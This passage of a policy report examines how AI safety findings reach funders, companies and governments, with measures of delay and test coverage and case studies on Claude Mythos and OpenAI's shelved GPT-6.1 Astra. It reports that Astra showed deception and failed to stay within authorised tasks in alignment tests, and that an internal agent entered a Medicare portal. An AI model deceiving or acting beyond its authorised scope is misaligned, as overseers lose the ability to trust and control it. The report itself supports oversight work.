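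The UK AI Security Institute promised faster decisions for its Challenge Fund. Its *Grants* page allows two to four weeks for shortlisting, typically two for the full application and up to four for the decision. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* reports a 12-week limit for the whole process. These are targets, not measured times. Decisions can be much faster in an emergency. In 2020, the privately funded Fast Grants programme promised them within 48 hours for Covid-19 research.

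A quick funding decision achieves little if the project is long. Twelve weeks of selection followed by a year of research takes about 15 months, in which horizons grow 17-fold. If the same selection period is followed by only eight weeks of research, horizons grow 2.4-fold. Rapid calls therefore suit short tests of current models, while ordinary grants suit methods that will still be useful when those models have been replaced.

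An agency could get answers even faster by choosing researchers before it has a question. It might sign contracts with ten university groups each year and pay each a small retainer. When a question arose, one group would have a week to accept it and five weeks to answer. Models' time horizons grow by about 30% in six weeks, so the answer would still describe models close to the current ones. The agency would have to pay the retainers even in months when it had no questions, and a group might have to interrupt other work to answer one.

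### Committees, fellowships and secondments

An advisory committee lets officials question several experts at once, and it can also show researchers what officials worry about. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports from 18 US state AI committees with the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of dangers, to find where policymakers' concerns overlapped with those of researchers in human-computer interaction. The two groups shared only some concerns, and the committees endorsed responsible AI without looking critically at how technology and society affect each other. Researchers in human-computer interaction are likely to notice that omission because it concerns their own approach. Still, other researchers could use such reports as a list of policymakers' questions.

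Fellowships and secondments place researchers in government temporarily. The American Association for the Advancement of Science has placed scientists in Congress since 1973, usually for a year. Under the US Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university can lend someone to a federal agency for up to two years, which may be extended by two more. *Position* (2024) argues that governments need this kind of expertise to choose priorities, turn them into workable policies and enforce them. A scientist working in a legislator's office can quickly point out that a proposed threshold is impossible to measure. But each fellow helps only one office, and a company or donor that pays the fellow's salary may gain influence there.

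The next table lists the time until a decision or a start date, because none of these programmes publishes how long its answers take to reach an official.

| Instrument | Speed | Reach | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | 12 days from meeting to publication in 2025, about two months in 2026 | Anyone | No funding |
| NIST AI Consortium | About two months from the call for members to the planned restart | Organisations that sign an agreement | Little room for informal contact |
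| Challenge Fund | Up to 12 weeks to a decision | Universities and non-profits worldwide | A total of only £5 million |
| Alignment Project | 23 weeks from the deadline to the announcement | 60 projects in 8 countries | No regular timetable |
| AI Safety Fund | Probably half a year or more from the call to the awards | 11 projects in the latest group | An industry body runs it |
| Advisory committee | Depends on its meetings | A few chosen experts | Members may have little contact with officials between meetings |
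| Fellowship or secondment | Months to recruit, then hours or days | One office | The expertise leaves with the person |

Governments can best answer an urgent question about a current model when they have a technical expert on staff who can define the question and a research group already under contract to answer it. Research agendas and large grants are better for problems that will still matter in two years.

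### When questions go stale or get lost

**Agendas can go out of date before researchers finish the work.** The Singapore Consensus addressed this with a new edition, which added a section on society's resilience and a companion report on AI agents. The revision was useful but came 14 months after the original, and models' time horizons grow almost 15-fold in that time. A better agenda would specify the threat and the method but not the model, so that researchers could test the strongest one available when they are ready. Officials could review the agenda every four months and remove questions they no longer need answered.

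Staff changes are harder to plan for. CAISI lost two directors within months in 2026, and a new director may not know why the last one commissioned a study. Written agreements help to some extent. When NIST renamed its consortium, existing members only had to sign an amendment, so the network survived, but its aims changed. Programmes can also lapse without a change of staff. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round of the Alignment Project for that summer. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page described a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, although other academic grants would follow. A researcher who had spent months on a bid would have good reason to be wary next time.

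Two named officials should be responsible for each question and record which decision it is meant to inform. If one official leaves, the other can explain the question to the successor. They can also tell the researchers to stop if the decision is cancelled.

**Governments tend to consult the same few experts.** Yoshua Bengio has leading roles in the *International AI Safety Report* and the UN's scientific panel, and he served on both Singapore committees. LawZero, a non-profit he founded, received one of the Alignment Project's grants. An expert of his standing is an obvious choice for each role, and none of this is evidence of favouritism. But if one person's judgement is wrong, the error can spread to all of these projects.

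Open calls are the main remedy funders have tried. The Alignment Project invited people who were new to the subject, and its grantees include economists at Yale and MIT who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control. Its grants were spread more widely across disciplines than across countries. Applications came from 42 countries, and researchers in 8 received grants. An agency that has research groups on contract could replace a third of them each year, although the new groups would be slower at first.

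The last problem is that universities reward papers more than advice. A professor who spends a month helping an official define a threshold may have nothing to show a promotion committee. A lawyer commenting on Transformer's article about the field's insularity complained that researchers expect somebody else to handle the policy side. The lawyer asked whether they could at least say who.

UK AISI is trying to change these incentives through its grants. Applicants must explain how their findings will reach the people who need them and how the work fits the needs of industry or regulators. The institute pays monthly in arrears once researchers report on agreed milestones, and it reviews a final report. The first Alignment Project awards date from February 2026, so it is too early to say whether these requirements produce better advice. They also don't help professors get promoted. Universities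 could count a policy memo as a research output if the official who received it confirms in writing what it was for. Agencies could make this easier by letting researchers publish the memo after the decision.

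## Checking whether findings change decisions

When an official acknowledges a university's policy memo, the university learns that the advice arrived, but not whether it changed a decision. Anyone who runs a larger exchange of findings has the same problem, because meetings, reports and agreements are easy to count, and the totals can rise without companies or governments changing what they do. Four measures are more informative: the delay at each step, the share of frontier models that outsiders test, the share of findings that get a recorded response, and whether someone independent can check that response.

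### Four measures and how to game them

Measuring delay requires five dates for each finding: when someone measured it, when it reached a person who could act, when that person responded, when any change took effect, and when someone retested. The gaps between these dates show where the delays occurred.

The easiest way to game this measure is to start counting late. OpenAI told Australia about the Medicare breach 29 days after its security team recorded the incident, but 83 days after the breach itself. Another way is to leave out unanswered findings. Suppose a company answers four of ten findings after 10 days each and leaves the other six open for 120 days. The median delay is 10 days for the answered findings, but at least 120 days for all ten. An accurate count therefore includes every open finding, using the number of days it has been open so far.

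Coverage is the number of model versions that outsiders tested before anyone used them, divided by the number of versions put into use. It should count versions because, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), companies frequently update their systems without giving outsiders access to reassess the risks. If coverage counted models instead, a company that submitted three models for testing and then released nine untested upgrades could claim full coverage, although outsiders had tested only 3 of its 12 versions. Coverage should also include internal models, since the agent that entered the Medicare portal was an internal model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside testing has used external interfaces before release, which reveals little about risks inside the company.

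Current figures suggest that coverage is low. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards and found that developers had done 68% of them internally. The same few outside evaluators appeared across companies, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that companies had published model-specific safety results for 31 of them, and for only nine by launch. The companies may have tested others privately, and many of the 857 were probably not frontier models, so the publication rate for the strongest models might be higher or lower.

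A recorded response states what the recipient did about a finding, or why it did nothing. It helps to track both the share of findings that got any response and the share that led to a change. A refusal with a good reason is a good result, and a company that acts on everything may be hearing only about problems that are easy to fix. Companies can raise the first share by sending standard acknowledgements. Evaluators can raise both by reporting many trivial flaws or by leaving out a serious one that the company would dispute. To guard against this, they can rate each finding's severity before the company replies and report the serious ones separately.

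The last measure is the share of responses that someone independent has checked, ideally by repeating the original test. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, gives a basic definition of independence. An AI company should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. The evaluator should keep full editorial control and disclose its methods, access and the terms of the work.

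An evaluator can meet such conditions and still have reasons to be lenient. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, criticises the forum's more detailed guidelines for not covering recent employment, past consulting and pending job offers. The guidelines also let an evaluator's donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and they cannot remove the evaluator's fear of losing access next time. The critic's tone is harsh, but any evaluator could easily declare a pending job offer as a conflict of interest.

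Companies can also present limited access as independent checking. On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the assessors credible but thinks the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) warns that even full access doesn't guarantee useful results. The measure should therefore count completed checks, and the checker should choose which responses to examine.

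The three shares multiply. If outsiders test 60% of model versions, companies respond to half of the findings, and someone checks half of the responses, only 15% of the problems that such tests can detect end in a checked response. This assumes that untested versions have as many problems as tested ones. A company that advertises 60% coverage may therefore have a much weaker overall record.

### The Belfer Center study

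In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (Belfer Center, Harvard, 18 November 2026), Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler measured responses to outside testing. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026.

The researchers split the reports into distinct findings and kept the adverse ones that rested on empirical evidence and concerned an identifiable model or developer. Each finding also had to describe a plausible safety hazard under AI companies' own published safety frameworks. This makes it hard for companies to object that the standard isn't theirs, but it may exclude harms that the frameworks neglect, such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

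For each finding, they looked for a public company document describing a specific measure, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a limit on access. The company had to say explicitly that it was responding to the finding, and the measure had to be proportionate to the risk. They searched separately for signs that policymakers had used the finding.

| What the study counted | Number |
|---|---|
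| Distinct findings in the 449 reports | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings the researchers could track | 211 |
| Findings that also met the criteria for significant risk | 179 |
| Significant-risk findings with a specific and proportionate public response | 25 (14%) |
| Significant-risk findings without one | 154 (86%) |
| Trackable findings that policymakers took up | 40 of 211 (19%) |
| Cases in which policymakers took binding action | 1 |

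The 14% probably understates how often companies act. They may fix a flaw without crediting the person who found it, or keep quiet because describing the fix would help attackers. Some may have replaced the model before anyone wrote a response. Companies had less than four months to respond publicly to findings from August 2026 before the study appeared. OpenAI's 2025 statement that it had fixed two flaws reported by CAISI is the kind of record the study looked for, but companies have little reason to publish one every time they fix a flaw.

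Other errors overstate the effect of findings. A company can credit an outsider for a change it had already planned, and a documented safeguard may not work. Policymakers can cite a finding that supports a decision they have already made. The study also had to rely on published reports, so it could not count CAISI's unpublished results or warnings that evaluators gave companies in private.

If companies had quietly and adequately fixed half of the 154 problems, the true response rate would be 57% instead of 14%. The study therefore can't establish how often companies act. It is much stronger evidence that outsiders usually can't tell whether a company has acted, so customers and officials have to make decisions without knowing which problems remain.

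The conclusion fits a view Casper had already argued for in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, that rules should force companies to disclose more. That view could also influence the count, which depends on judging whether a response is "proportionate". But a company that disagrees with its score can publish the missing response.

The Belfer Center study compares AI evaluation with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal procedures for access, response, repair, verification and follow-up could make companies act more consistently. Requiring companies to answer every serious finding in writing within 30 days would be an easy first step. This would put any refusal to fix a problem on record, though it would not force the company to fix it.

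### From Claude Mythos Preview to a testing framework

The Mythos case shows how the delay measure works when a finding passes from a company to a government. The table gives the number of days since Anthropic's announcement.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days | Evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview and restricts access | 0 | Shown: Anthropic gives the model's hacking skills as the reason |
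| By 14 April | UK AISI publishes its tests | At most 7 | Shown: it tested this model, with early access from the company |
| 4 May | Axios reports that the White House is considering safety reviews | 27 | Probable |
| 6 May | Kevin Hassett, an economic adviser to the president, says officials are studying an order on vetting new models | 29 | Strong: Bloomberg's account gives Mythos as an example of the models concerned |
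| 21 May | The White House postpones a planned signing | 44 | Shown, but to worries about American competitiveness |
| 2 June | President Trump signs the order | 56 | Strong for Mythos, none for UK AISI's tests |
| 11 June | Epoch AI reviews the public evidence | 65 | Too late to affect the order |
| 3 August | The White House announces that the testing framework is final | 118 | Shown: the order required it |

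If the leading models' time horizons doubled every 110 days, they grew about 2.1-fold, or 1.07 doublings, in the 118 days between the announcement and the framework. About half a doubling came between the announcement and the order, and slightly more between the order and the framework. With METR's slowest and fastest January estimates, the total would be 0.6 and 1.3 doublings, respectively.

These figures probably understate the delay. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that partner companies had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement, so Anthropic must have known about the model's skills earlier. The end date is also too early, because a finding changes how a government tests models only when the first test takes place under the new rules. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, reported that the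 White House had not said when companies would begin using the framework.

Anthropic made the fastest decision. It limited Mythos Preview to 11 partner organisations and more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software, and offered up to $100 million in credits to help them find and fix flaws. It also promised to report publicly within 90 days, by 6 July, on what it had learned. Outsiders can easily check whether it met that deadline.

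The best evidence connecting Mythos to the order is Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026), which describes a planned vetting system for models "like Anthropic PBC's Mythos". Anthropic had also said in April that it was discussing the model's abilities with US officials. Mythos therefore probably at least hastened the order.

The idea predates Mythos, however. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026) notes that many of the proposals were in the Biden order that Trump had revoked. Mythos therefore explains the timing of the new order better than its content. No public evidence connects UK AISI's tests to the new order, and officials may have relied entirely on Anthropic and their own agencies.

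The decision also became weaker before it was adopted. Hassett had compared the planned process to drug approval, in which a product must be proven safe before release, but the final scheme was voluntary. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the government's review window fell from a proposed 90 days to 30 after the postponement. A record that lists only "executive order signed" would miss this change, so records should also compare what officials first proposed with what they adopted.

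Dates alone are poor evidence that one event caused another, as two coincidences show. The European Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic on access to Mythos the day before Trump signed the order, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026), but there is no sign that one caused the other. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, notes that the framework came weeks after AI agents had broken into real companies. Those break-ins may have influenced the details, but they cannot explain the deadline, which the order had set in June.

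### Whether Mythos was as capable as Anthropic said

Officials acted on a finding that outsiders had only partly checked. Anthropic had described a large improvement in finding software flaws and in exploiting them (turning a known flaw into a working attack). Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the public evidence for each skill.

To measure how well models exploit flaws, the reviewers combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some sceptics had seen little difference between the two models, partly because they had looked at results for an early version of Mythos. Several of the first benchmarks were also nearly saturated, which hid the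 gap.

The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. 21 notable organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April than their 2025 level, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic's credits had also paid for far more searching, and nobody had an unsaturated benchmark that could separate the model's skill from the extra spending. In curl, a heavily audited software library that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. It was more clearly better at avoiding false alarms overall and at judging which flaws were serious.

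If older models could already find many of the flaws, defenders should start looking without waiting for access to the newest model. A jump in models' ability to exploit flaws, by contrast, gives defenders less time to install fixes. Epoch AI published this analysis nine days after Trump signed the order, but more than seven weeks before the framework was final, so officials still had time to use it.

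The review's analysis was independent, but many of the scores it used came from system cards written by the developers. UK AISI's tests supplied some of the most important outside evidence. Repeating a few of the developers' tests would have made the review stronger.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

There are far fewer steps between a finding and a decision when one company runs the test, sets the standard and makes the decision. Reuters reported on 28 September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of its standards in alignment tests. The *Wall Street Journal* reported problems with deception and with staying within authorised tasks.

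Outsiders could confirm that OpenAI did not release the model in October, that a named executive had given a reason, and that OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. They could not repeat the tests on an unreleased model, find out how badly it had failed, or rule out that commercial reasons had contributed. They also could not calculate the delay, because 28 September is the date of the news, not of the test or the decision.

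The explanation is still fairly credible, because OpenAI gave up a planned product release and a company is unlikely to hide an ordinary commercial problem behind something as embarrassing as a deceptive model. But shelving a release does not necessarily stop a company from using a model internally. OpenAI could settle both questions by letting one of its new outside assessors read the test results and confirm how staff may use the model.

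The case would not count as a response in the Belfer Center study, because OpenAI was acting on its own tests. A company may often act on its own findings but ignore those of outsiders, or do the reverse, so it should record its responses to internal and external findings separately.

### A quarterly check

An official, a laboratory or a university can run the following check in an afternoon if staff record the dates as they go. Checking 20 findings at 15 minutes each takes five hours. The numerical limits are suggestions.

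1. List every finding sent or received in the past three months and every older one that is still open. Mark the serious ones.
2. Fill in the four measures, using the column for your organisation.

| Measure | Official | Laboratory | University |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median delay, including open findings | From receiving a finding to making a decision | From first noticing a problem to fixing it | From measuring a result to getting it to someone who can act |
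| Coverage | New model versions that a government or independent tester examined before release | Versions, including internal ones, that outsiders tested before use | Current versions on which the group has tested its main findings |
| Recorded responses | Findings answered with a decision or a reason | Outside findings answered with a change or a reason | Findings for which the recipient gave a decision or a reason |
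| Independent checks | Decisions whose evidence someone outside the agency checked | Responses that an outsider retested and may write about | Responses that the group or another outsider retested |

3. Write each share as a count, such as "3 of 8", because with eight findings a single response changes the share by more than 12 percentage points. Compare it with the total for the past year.
4. Look for warning signs: a serious finding unanswered after 30 days, any finding still open after 110 days (one doubling time), or a new version that nobody outside has tested.
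5. Ask someone outside the team to pick one serious finding at random and trace it by date. For each later decision, write "shown" if a document or a participant connects the two, "probable" if there is only indirect evidence, and "followed" if there is only the order of events.
6. Ask the people who made the decision what they would have done without the finding. If the answer is "the same", record no effect.
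7. Choose the slowest step, name one person to shorten it, and set a date before the next check.
8. Publish the counts, along with the number of findings left out and the reasons.
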